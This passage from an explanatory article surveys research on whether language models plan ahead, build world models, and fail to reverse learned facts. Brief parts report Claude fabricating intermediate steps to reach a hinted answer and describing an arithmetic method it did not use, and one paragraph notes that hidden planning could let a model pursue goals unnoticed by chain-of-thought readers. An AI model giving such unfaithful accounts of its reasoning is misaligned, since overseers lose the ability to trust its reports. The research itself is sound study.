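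The team also saw Claude work backwards in a chain of thought. When given a hard mathematical problem, such as finding the cosine of a large number, and a hint about the answer, it sometimes made up an intermediate result that would lead to the hinted answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues had to infer such behaviour from models' outputs, but here the attribution graph showed the hint affecting the supposed calculation.

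A year later, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the carrot experiment on a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a different tool. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), they trained one copy of a model to describe its activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from the description. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They edited it so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and the carrots became cheese, then rebuilt the activity from both versions and shifted Opus's activity in the direction of the difference. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" were then the most common endings. Some of the other lines were odd, including one about a mouse "in a house of a cat".

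This is good evidence that what Opus represents at the line break affects the rhyme, but weaker evidence that Opus composed the line. Without the push, Opus wrote the same line that Anthropic had published for Haiku in March 2025, which Opus may have seen in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that their descriptions contain invented details, such as the name of a king the text never mentions, though the general theme is usually right.

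### Forward and backward planning

Many studies before and after Anthropic's looked for plans in a simpler way, by training a small program to guess a model's later words from its present activity. A correct guess doesn't prove that there is a plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Anyone could guess its later tokens, but the model needs no plan to produce them. Ameisen had worked on the Claude study, and he and Hanna turned its findings into a definition with two conditions:

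- Forward planning: something inside the model represents a later word and causes the model to write it.
- Backward planning: the same representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to it.

When a model reads "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin", it might already represent "Austin", and that might cause it to write "Austin" two words later. This would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

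Hanna and Ameisen tested five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, on sentences where a small word depends on the word after it. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an", because "accountant" comes next. The two smallest models always chose "a", which is more common in English. The largest chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it, and among the models in between, the larger ones did better. In the largest model, features for "accountant" activated features for "an". Turning off the "accountant" features made the model less likely to write "an" where it was needed, and making them five times stronger corrected many of its mistakes. Neither change had much effect where "a" was right, because the models write "a" by default.

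Models might treat "an accountant" as one long word because it is a stock phrase, so Hanna and Ameisen also tested them on a case about five dogs of which four have left. The next words should be "is 1", which is hardly a stock phrase, and the models used features similar to those for "an accountant". Some of the smaller models could work out that one dog remained but still wrote "are".

On rhyming couplets, the same models planned much less. The largest found a proper rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, it switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which is forward planning. To test for backward planning, they cut the last word off the changed line and off the original line, and had the model finish both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the changed line had led up to the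 new rhyme, the model should have reached that rhyme more often from it, but it did so about equally often from both. Judging by the attribution graphs, the model wrote most of the line without using the rhyme, and only near the end did it look back at the first line for the sound it needed. In a few couplets, the largest models prepared a short phrase such as "in the night", but not a whole line.

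Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining does little to reward planning. If the model wrongly predicts "a" instead of "an" during pretraining, it still reads "an" from the real text next, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own output, and they think this may reward planning more.

### Planning or improvising?

Nainani, Watts and colleagues had already proposed a similar standard in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025). They count a model as planning for a later word if it has a feature that promotes that word, and turning the feature down early changes the next token, changes something between that token and the later word, and removes the later word from the text. If the feature matters only just before the word appears, they count the model as improvising.

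The researchers gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion weights. It answered, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The rhyme is good, but by this standard the model improvised it. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last word, where the sound of "grab it" and the sense of compulsion in "had to" both favoured it. A good couplet, or any other successful text, is therefore poor evidence that its writer planned it.

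They also applied the standard to 60 short programming problems that the model could solve. They classed 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and could not classify the other 36. An earlier version of the model, without training to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. The earlier version still made plans, but some were bad. On one problem, it had features for two formulas, and it wrote the right formula when the researchers turned down the feature for the wrong one. They concluded that the later training had made the model better at choosing among plans but had not created its ability to plan. That resembles what reinforcement learning did for mathematics in small models, though 13 problems is a small sample.

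The standard may also be too easy to meet. In the formula problem, which asks for a function to find a tetrahedral number, the researchers trace the plan for the "2" in the formula to a feature active at the word "find". The model had not yet read which number to find, and later words could not affect its activity at that word, so the feature cannot have been a plan for this formula. Turning it down may simply have disrupted the program the model then wrote.

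### Where models keep the rhyme

The two small-model results suggest that planning a line of verse is rare. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *What's the Plan?*, calling hidden planning universal on the basis of 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights.

Their method needs no replacement model. They averaged a model's activity at the end of 85 lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and took the difference. Adding this difference to its activity at the end of a new first line pushes the model from one rhyme to the other. In nearly all the models, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the original one did without the push. The words before the rhyme changed as well. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights wrote of something soaring "where true joy will sing". When pushed towards "light", the model wrote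 of something soaring "bathed in a golden light".

To check that the second line led up to its rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model finish what was left. All 23 models returned to the original rhyme more often than chance. The models also switched between "a" and "an" when the researchers pushed them towards a different answer to a question.

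These findings conflict less with Hanna and Ameisen's than the word "universal" suggests. Beating chance is a lower standard than showing that a changed line suits its new rhyme better than the old line did. "Bathed in a golden" makes "light" a very likely next word, but a model could begin that phrase halfway through the line. In Gemma 2, Maar and colleagues found two parts of the network that carry the rhyme forward from the first line, and these mostly affected the output towards the end of the second. The push also doesn't show that a model had chosen a rhyme at the end of the first line, since it may only change the sound that the model later retrieves.

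Ma and Rui (2026) tested for that difference in *Where's the Plan?*. In the largest models of three families, a simple program could predict the coming rhyme much better from the activity at the line break than from the activity a word later. To test whether the models used that information, they ran pairs of first lines, such as one ending in "fright" and the same line ending in "fear", and copied the activity from one run into the other at either the rhyme word or the line break. The table shows how often the second line then took the copied rhyme in four of the 14 models.

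| Model | Copied at the rhyme word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion weights | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma 3 model used what it had stored at the line break. When Ma and Rui changed a single layer of that model, the effect peaked at 63 per cent, while it never exceeded 7 per cent in the other 13 models. Five small attention components accounted for about 90 per cent of the effect in that model. The results come from only five pairs of lines, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

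The other models look back at the rhyme word in the context when they have to produce a rhyme. Nobody yet knows why some models plan and others don't. Size alone doesn't explain it, because the Llama model, which doesn't plan, is more than twice as large as the Gemma, which does.

### Beyond a line of verse

Rhymes are unusually easy to plan for, because the first line fixes the sound and position of the rhyming word. Researchers studying longer texts have mostly looked at what a model's internal activity reveals about later text, without showing that the model uses that information.

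Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, sorted a model's activity into a limited set of codes and measured how much the code A before an answer reveals about the code B later on. The measure is

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

where p(a, b) is how often the two codes occur together, and the sum runs over all pairs. If each code takes two values equally often and the two always match, the result is log 2, or 0.69. If they are unrelated, it is zero. In tasks such as finding a path through a network, the activity before the answer carried information about tokens well beyond the next one. Where only local grammar mattered, nearly all the information concerned the next token. The models also kept traces of correct answers that they didn't go on to write. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare these figures only with one another, and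 do not treat any of them as an amount of planning.

Planning is more clearly limited when models reason in a chain of thought. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small programs to predict a model's final answer from its activity at every point in its reasoning, on 12 kinds of task. One task was to decide whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. While the model counted, the program's predictions were no better than chance, and their accuracy passed 90 per cent only when the model had counted the last digit. On easier questions, the model's activity contained an early but vague hint of the answer. They tested a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and a smaller model that they had trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks. Both planned only a step or so ahead, which doesn't support the suggestion that such training would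 make models plan much further.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested for planning in stories, which need looser plans. Four models with 24 to 32 billion weights wrote 2,000 long stories, and another model marked 23,355 events in them, each of which changed something within a character, between characters or in the world around them. A simple program that read a model's internal activity at the end of one event could predict the kinds of change in at least the next four events better than by guessing from how often each kind occurred. But a program that read only the story so far did about as well for every event except the next, so most of the apparent foresight was already available from the text.

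The model's activity revealed more about the next event in the story than the text did, but only about what kind of event it would be. Events were on average about 340 characters, or 60 words, apart, which is much longer than a line of verse. Jung and colleagues could make one model write more or fewer events involving relationships by pushing its activity at every token. This shows that the push affects the story, but not that the model had settled on an event in advance. Gemma 4 did not respond in the same way, though its next events were at least as easy to predict.

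### Could GPT-4 plan?

The longest hidden plans that researchers have shown models making and using span a line of verse, or about six to eight tokens. The strongest evidence for backward planning over that distance comes from Anthropic's own examples with Claude. In most open models that outsiders have tested, the evidence covers only a word or a short phrase.

That is enough to refute the idea that a program that writes one token at a time cannot prepare for what comes later. It also weakens Bubeck and colleagues' explanation for GPT-4's trouble with endings. Being unable to revise earlier text makes such tasks harder, but it does not prevent a model from choosing an ending first.

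It is unknown whether GPT-4 planned ahead in this way, because OpenAI never released its weights and none of these studies examined it. It was almost certainly much larger than the Qwen models that managed "an accountant", so it could probably prepare for a word or two. But Hinton and CBS meant more than that by planning. In the riddle about the house, a plan is a choice of which rooms to paint. GPT-4 may have worked out the answer before writing it, much as Claude worked out Texas before answering "Austin", or it may have done so while writing. Evidence that a model chose a rhyme one line ahead doesn't show which happened. The experiments are consistent with Hinton's claim that GPT-4 could plan, though less well than people, but they don't come close to proving it.

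Hidden planning also matters for safety, because a model that could plan far ahead without writing anything down could pursue a goal that nobody reading its chain of thought would notice. This is partly why Hanna and Ameisen studied it. They found little complex planning in models of up to 14 billion weights, but the planning they did find increased with model size. No one has published a comparable test of the largest models of late 2026.

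## Do models represent how the world works, or rely on separate shortcuts?

A model that prepares the word "rabbit" a line ahead represents a later word internally. To solve Hinton's riddle about the house as a person would, it also needs to represent the rooms and how their colours change. Researchers use the term "world model" for an internal representation of a situation's state and the rules by which that state changes.

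People who accept the prediction argument expect training to produce world models, because a compact account of what a text describes helps predict far more of the text than any single word pattern does. Sceptics reply that a large network can store many narrow rules that could together give the same answers. Papers from 2026 still disagree. *From Tokens to States* holds that language models develop internal representations of the world "far richer than their token-level objective requires", while *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* calls the models "often reactive rather than truly predictive". The difference should appear in unfamiliar cases, where a world model still applies but a narrow rule may not.

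### A board inside a network

The experiment that persuaded Andrew Ng was an early attempt to settle this question by looking inside a network. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, built like a language model, on 20 million games of Othello. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as C4, without the board or the rules. A program chose each move at random from the legal ones.

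After training, the network's top-ranked next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

They then looked for the board with a probe, a small program that learns to read a particular fact from a network's activity. Using the network's activity and the true boards from many partial games, they trained it to label each square black, white or empty. On positions not used in training, the best probe got 1.7 per cent of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26 per cent wrong on an untrained network, whose activity still contains traces of the moves. The simplest probes, which only add up weighted numbers, did badly even on the trained network. Nanda,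 Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that these probes could also find the board if they labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, instead of by colour.

An accurate probe shows that information is present in the network's activity, but the network may not use it. To test this, Li and colleagues altered the activity so that the probe's reading changed for a single square, then checked which moves the network predicted. The new predictions fitted the altered board with an average of 0.12 errors per position, while the original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when compared with the same board. The edits worked just as well on positions that no legal game can reach.

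The network therefore used a representation of the board, though it was trained only to predict moves. This is strong evidence against the idea that training on prediction can teach a model only which tokens tend to occur together. But Othello is a tiny world with exact rules, and 20 million games cover it far more thoroughly than text covers the real world.

### Places and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map in real language models, Meta's Llama-2 family. They ran 39,585 place names through each model and trained simple probes to read latitude and longitude from the activity at the end of each name. They scored the probes on places left out of the training with

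R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the average. The largest model, with 70 billion weights, scored 0.91 for places around the world and 0.86 for places in the United States, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. Probes for dates scored 0.84 on the years in which historical figures died and 0.89 on the release dates of songs, films and books.

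Gurnee and Tegmark explained how a probe could produce a map that the model doesn't have. If the model only marks each place with its country, a probe trained on true coordinates can learn to put everything marked "France" in the middle of France, and the result will look like a map the model learned. To test for this, they trained probes with one country left out at a time. On a scale where chance gives an error of 0.5, the error for places in the left-out country rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes put these countries in roughly the right direction from the others but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model itself had learned some geography.

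They also found single units in the network whose activity alone tracked location or date. They considered this strong evidence that the model uses the information, but only conjectured that the information is part of a fuller model of the world. Coordinates and dates don't describe causes, and Mitchell and Krakauer thought knowledge of causes essential to understanding. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used the same data and found curved arrangements of places and dates in the smallest Llama-2 model. The straight scales that the 2023 probes assumed may therefore only approximate the model's representations.

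### Good taxi routes from a bad map

A network can also do well on the usual tests without a world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) described a game like Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 squares high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because a column is rarely full.

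Researchers proposed a stricter test and tried it on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They generated routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides, wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained networks to predict the next direction. For new pairs of points, the network trained on shortest routes gave valid directions 99 per cent of the time, and 97 per cent of its routes were the shortest possible. A probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's activity 91 per cent of the time.

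The stricter test checks whether the network treats two taxis alike when they are at the same corner with the same destination, since they have the same choices ahead however they got there. The network rarely did, scoring 0.10 where a true map scores 1. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the routes of another network, which they had trained on random wandering. The map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. Real routes with errors added at the same rate gave a map much closer to Manhattan's real one, so occasional errors can't explain the result.

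A program then forced the networks to make detours, as a closed street would. At each turn, it had a set probability of replacing the network's choice with another legal direction that still left a way to the destination. The table shows how often the whole route was still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
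| Trained on random wandering | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 tokens, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of test routes would include at least one. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour usually made the network fail.

The network trained on random wandering handled detours far better, although its map was also faulty and it scored only 0.50 on the same-corner test. Its training data included taxis in all sorts of positions, while the other network's data contained only shortest routes. Part of the failure therefore came from narrow training data. Web text is much more varied than a set of shortest routes, so the detour results are a poor guide to how often language models fail.

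Vafa and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on puzzles about three people in three seats. It solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, GPT-4 often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected the same clue after the other. It scored 0.21 on the test of treating equivalent situations alike. This is some of the most direct evidence about the model that Hinton praised, and it counts against the idea that GPT-4 answered such puzzles from one consistent picture of the situation.

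### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Astronomers could predict where planets would go before they knew why. Johannes Kepler found in the 17th century that each planet follows an ellipse, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network could take the same step. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. Its R² on new systems was above 0.9999.

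Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further, on examples of the force acting on a planet. A network that had already learned Newton's law should need few examples, and its predictions after seeing them should reveal what it had assumed. The network predicted the forces poorly. A program that searches for formulas found a different law in the network's predictions for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), so distance from the sun made no difference. A simple method given the true positions, speeds and masses recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so the task was possible.

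In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave three leading language models of 2025, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other moments were poor. The models could almost certainly have stated Newton's law of gravitation, which appears in countless texts, but they failed to recognise that it applied.

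*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) identifies specific reasons why the orbit network failed. Vafa's group had divided each axis of space into 7,000 intervals and made every interval a separate token. Such a network starts training with no information about which intervals are close together, and this one learned that only roughly. Without accurate distances, it could not have worked out a law that depends on distance.

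Liu and colleagues gave their own networks positions as ordinary numbers, and varied how many past positions each could use. Newton's laws need only two. Over a short time Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is now the planet's position and a is its acceleration, which depends on the force. With only two positions available, the network's activity contained the force almost exactly (R² of 0.999) and the dimensions of the ellipse less exactly (about 0.9). With 100 positions the pattern reversed, to 0.998 for the ellipse and about 0.9 for the force. The network with the longer record also made better predictions, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise.

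This experiment was easier than the original because the strength of the sun's pull never varied and the network did not have to infer any masses. It also relied on probes, so it does not prove that the networks used the information the probes found. Still, it helps explain the earlier result. Kepler's ellipses describe orbits accurately and compactly, and they work better than forces for predicting a planet's next position. Training on prediction favors whatever description predicts best, which need not explain why planets move or help with a different question.

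Othello networks show something similar. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the wrong board often allowed the same legal moves as the true one. The network had recovered "enough of" the board for its task. That partial board also helped with other tasks. A network already trained on Othello moves learned to tell which colour had more discs with 96 per cent accuracy, against 75 per cent for one that started from scratch.

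### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Most of these networks were small and learned a single task. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace how a full language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. Two calculations run side by side:

- One is approximate. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92.
- The other deals only with last digits. A feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5.

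Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate can be rough because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum picks out the right one.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. The attribution graph for the 95 in this conversation contained the same two calculations as before. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of calculating internally. The experiments with hints had shown that written reasoning can leave out what decided an answer. Here Claude described a procedure it had not used, so its correct description of the school method is little evidence of how it adds.

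Claude's method looks like a shortcut, since it combines a rough estimate with a memorised table of single-digit sums. But the feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in texts where no sum was written out. These included a table of astronomical observations, where a period beginning at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes should end at minute 45, a table of business costs that rose by a regular amount, and academic references. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so its volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9, Claude gave the year as 1998. They do not yet know how Claude recognises that such texts call for addition.

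### World models and shortcuts in the same model

A network can represent part of a situation accurately and use that representation for some purposes while relying on narrower rules for others. Claude used both methods when it reached Austin through Texas and also by a direct association with Dallas. The two pictures exclude each other only if "world model" means one coherent account that a network applies to everything and "shortcut" means a link between particular words. The taxi and orbit networks show that excellent prediction doesn't guarantee such a world model, and the addition feature is far too general to be such a shortcut.

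In one medical example, Claude used an internal account of what was wrong with a patient. Lindsey and colleagues described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked Claude what other symptom to check. Claude suggested disturbed vision, a sign of pre-eclampsia, which is a dangerous condition of pregnancy. The prompt never named pre-eclampsia, but features for it were active in the model. When the researchers weakened those features, Claude instead suggested asking about poor appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. In a similar case about a man with heart trouble, the researchers could not tell whether Claude was weighing the possible diagnoses or following simpler associations.

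This means Hinton is right that prediction can produce representations of what a text is about, and that models use some of them. His stronger claim, that accurate prediction requires understanding, does not follow, because a network can predict accurately with an account of the world that fails on other questions.

Larger models can also represent a new situation internally and then fail to use that representation. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) arranged unrelated words on an invisible grid and gave models a long list of words produced by wandering between neighbouring squares. Inside four open models with 4 to 27 billion weights, the activity for each word came to reflect its place on the grid. The researchers then added a few examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down, and asked the models to apply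 it to another word. On a grid of 16 words, the models were right about 40 per cent of the time. When the prompt included each word's coordinates, some models got more than 75 per cent, which shows that those models could learn the rule itself.

Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert" because a probe can find them but they play little part in the answer. The leading reasoning-trained models they tested did better, perhaps because these models could work out the grid in a chain of thought, but still made many mistakes. In September 2026, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* reported that a few worked examples can get models to use such representations. Whether a model uses its representations may therefore depend partly on the prompt.

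## Why do models that learn "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"?

A model may be able to use a fact stored only in its weights when the prompt contains one half of the fact, but not when it contains the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, published in September 2023, Berglund, Tong and colleagues found that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" could not answer questions that need "B is A", a failure they called the reversal curse. Marcus's example of Tom Cruise's mother, whose son the models could not name, came from this study.

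### Invented celebrities

The researchers used invented facts to be sure that a model had been trained on each fact in only one order. GPT-4 made up names and descriptions of celebrities, and the researchers paired them at random. For 30 of these people, the training sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, they put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact came in 30 wordings, all in the same order. Facts about a third group of 30 appeared in both orders, in separate sentences, so that the model might learn that such sentences can be reversed.

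Berglund and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI base model from 2020, which means they trained it a little further, on these 3,600 sentences. They asked it about the first two groups in wordings it had not seen. The table gives scores for the largest version, which has 175 billion weights. For the last column, the researchers put the sentence in the prompt instead of training the model on it.

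| Order in the sentence | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order | Reverse order, sentence in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

An answer had to match the expected text exactly, which is easier for a short name than for a description. This partly explains the 50 per cent.

A model that scores zero could still have become slightly more likely to give the right name, so the researchers also compared the probability it gave that name with the probability it gave a random name from the training sentences. In one run of the largest model, the right name typically had a probability of about 1 in 35,000 and a random name about 1 in 29,000. Across four sizes of GPT-3, with three runs each, they found no statistically significant difference, and so no sign that learning "A is B" had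 made the models more likely to produce "B is A".

"The Reversal Curse" reports that scores in the reverse direction stayed near zero with different training settings, about eleven times as many training sentences, and Meta's Llama-1 models. Training on instructions gave the same pattern. When the instructions put the question before the answer, Llama models answered more than 80 per cent of new questions correctly. When the instructions put the answer first ("Answer with *Charlotte's Web* when you see..."), the models answered fewer than 7 per cent correctly.

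### GPT-4 and the parents of celebrities

The group also tested GPT-4 on real people, with no extra training. They asked it to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film website IMDb. It succeeded 79 per cent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it each parent's name and asked for a child, it named the celebrity 33 per cent of the time. It had ten attempts at each question, in case it named a sibling first, and needed only one correct answer.

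Berglund and colleagues called their conclusions from this test tentative. They did not know what was in GPT-4's training data, so they could not tell which facts appeared there in one order and which in both. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing personal information, which could have made it decline questions about celebrities' parents. A slightly different prompt might also have raised the score. To check whether OpenAI's later training caused the result, they ran the test on Llama-1 base models, which were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

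"The Reversal Curse" somewhat exaggerates the gap because it kept only parents whom GPT-4 had already named. Even a model equally good in both directions would do worse on a new question than on questions chosen because it had answered them correctly. But that bias could hardly explain why GPT-4 was right only 33 per cent of the time when asked to name the child from the parent.

### The same sentence in the context

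The last column of the table shows that a kind of model that scored zero after training on a sentence scored 100 per cent when the sentence was in its context. Even the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million weights, reversed at least 96 per cent of the facts this way. The model could therefore make sense of the reversed question and produce the right kind of answer, but nothing in its weights led from the description back to the name.

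The context test is easy, however, because a model could succeed by copying the name from the prompt. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that models grasp how such relations work in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*. They trained small models from scratch on text about invented families. For some families, the text stated that A is the father of B but never that B is the son of A. Under the best training conditions, the models answered "Who is the son of A?" correctly more than 95 per cent of the time. They must have learned how "father" and "son" are related, since the text never called B anyone's son. But that question names A and asks for B, which is the same order as in the training text. Scores fell steeply when the question named B and asked for A, so the models had learned what the words mean but could retrieve the fact only when given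 A.

### What left-to-right training leaves out

The probability of a text that contains both A and B can be split up in two ways:

P(A, B) = P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B)

where P(B | A) is the probability of B given A. When a model predicts "A is B" from left to right, training adjusts its estimates of P(A) and P(B | A). In principle these determine P(A | B) as well. But to find the right name for a description, the model would have to go through every name it has met and compare how likely each is to come before that description. It has a fixed amount of computation for the next token, and nothing in the sentence rewards it for doing this. Berglund and colleagues suggested that learning the sentence adds information about B to the model's representation of A and leaves its representation of B alone.

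If this is the cause, learning the same sentences in a different way should remove the failure. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* using GLM, a family of models that can also learn by filling in blanks, predicting a hidden stretch of text from the words on both sides. After next-token training on the invented celebrities, versions with 2 billion and 10 billion weights both scored 0 per cent on the reversed questions. When fine-tuned by filling in blanks instead, they scored 88 and 74 per cent. Adapting the blank-filling method to Llama raised its reversed score by about 70 points.

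Other work suggests that models store facts for lookup in one direction. Berglund and colleagues cite studies in which editing a fact inside a model did not change the reversed fact. They also cite Roger Grosse and colleagues, who estimated how much individual training examples affect a model's output, in models of up to 52 billion weights. Examples that put A before B had far more influence on predicting B from A than examples in the opposite order, and the same held for translation from English into Mandarin. Grosse's group studied pretraining, so the failure isn't limited to fine-tuning on a few thousand sentences.

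The form of the training sentences matters in another way. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models on the invented celebrities and tested them with open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. The table gives the range of scores, which for open questions measure how much of the correct answer appeared in the reply.

| Training sentences | Open: name to description | Open: description to name | Multiple choice, both directions |
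|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 92–97% | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | 5–11% | 85–94% | 22–31% |

The bottom right-hand figures are about what random guessing would give. A model that had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne could name him when asked who composed it, but could not pick him from a list of four. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to start from names when recalling facts. When they asked four of the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the models built that fact around a person's name 70 to 100 per cent of the time. A model trained on name-first sentences can go from each name in the list to its description and check which one fits. A model trained on description-first sentences also starts from the names, but it has not learned to get from a name to a description. Asked about "Abyssal Melodies",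 one Llama model confidently attributed the piece to Xavier Pendleton, another invented celebrity.

Common facts probably appear in both orders in a model's training text, because there is so much of it. But Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that most facts are rare, and that a fact mentioned once can appear in only one order. Some famous texts also appear in only one order. In March 2024 GPT-4 could give the line of the American anthem that follows "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there". When asked which line comes before that next line, it gave the one about the rocket's red glare, which is one line too early.

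### Training on reversed text

Golovneva and colleagues proposed training the model on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed. Their best versions keep names intact, so "Cruise was born in Syracuse to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse in born was Cruise". The model learns the backward text much as it would learn a second language. They tested this on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each beginning with the person's name. When asked which person matched a given set of details, a model with ordinary training scored 0 per cent, and one also trained on reversed text scored 99 per cent.

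Both scored zero when given only a birth date. In the reversed biographies the name comes after all the other details, so the model had apparently linked it to the whole set and could not recall it from one detail alone. Gains on real text were also modest. Given a parent's name and ten attempts to name the celebrity child, models with 1.4 billion weights succeeded 10.4 per cent of the time after reverse training and 3.9 per cent without it.

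Another approach, which takes fewer resources, uses the difference between facts stored in a model's weights and facts in its context. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, a controlled comparison from 2025, found that models reversed facts better when they read them in context than after fine-tuning on them. Fine-tuning worked better still when researchers first had a model draw inferences from the facts in its context, then added those inferences to the training text. The advantage of context was smaller for sentences about nonsense words.

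Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, dispute the view, previously held by many researchers, that the failure is a fixed limit of models that write from left to right. After fine-tuning on specially designed data, a model with 1 billion weights answered half of the reversed questions, compared with almost none after fine-tuning on ordinary data.

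### One fact or two?

A model that answers both "A is B" and "B is A" questions might store one fact that it can retrieve either way, or two separate facts. To find out which, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry looked inside two models that had learned by filling in blanks, in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (April 2026). The models were BERT, which reads in both directions, and Gemma 3, which reads from left to right and which they trained to complete each sentence after first seeing a copy of it with gaps. On the invented celebrities, BERT answered 86.4 per cent of the reversed questions correctly and Gemma 45.0 per cent.

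They then repeated the training without ever hiding A, the answer to a reversed question, and scores on reversed questions fell to zero. The remedy therefore works only if the model practises producing A from B, which is close to teaching it the reversed fact directly.

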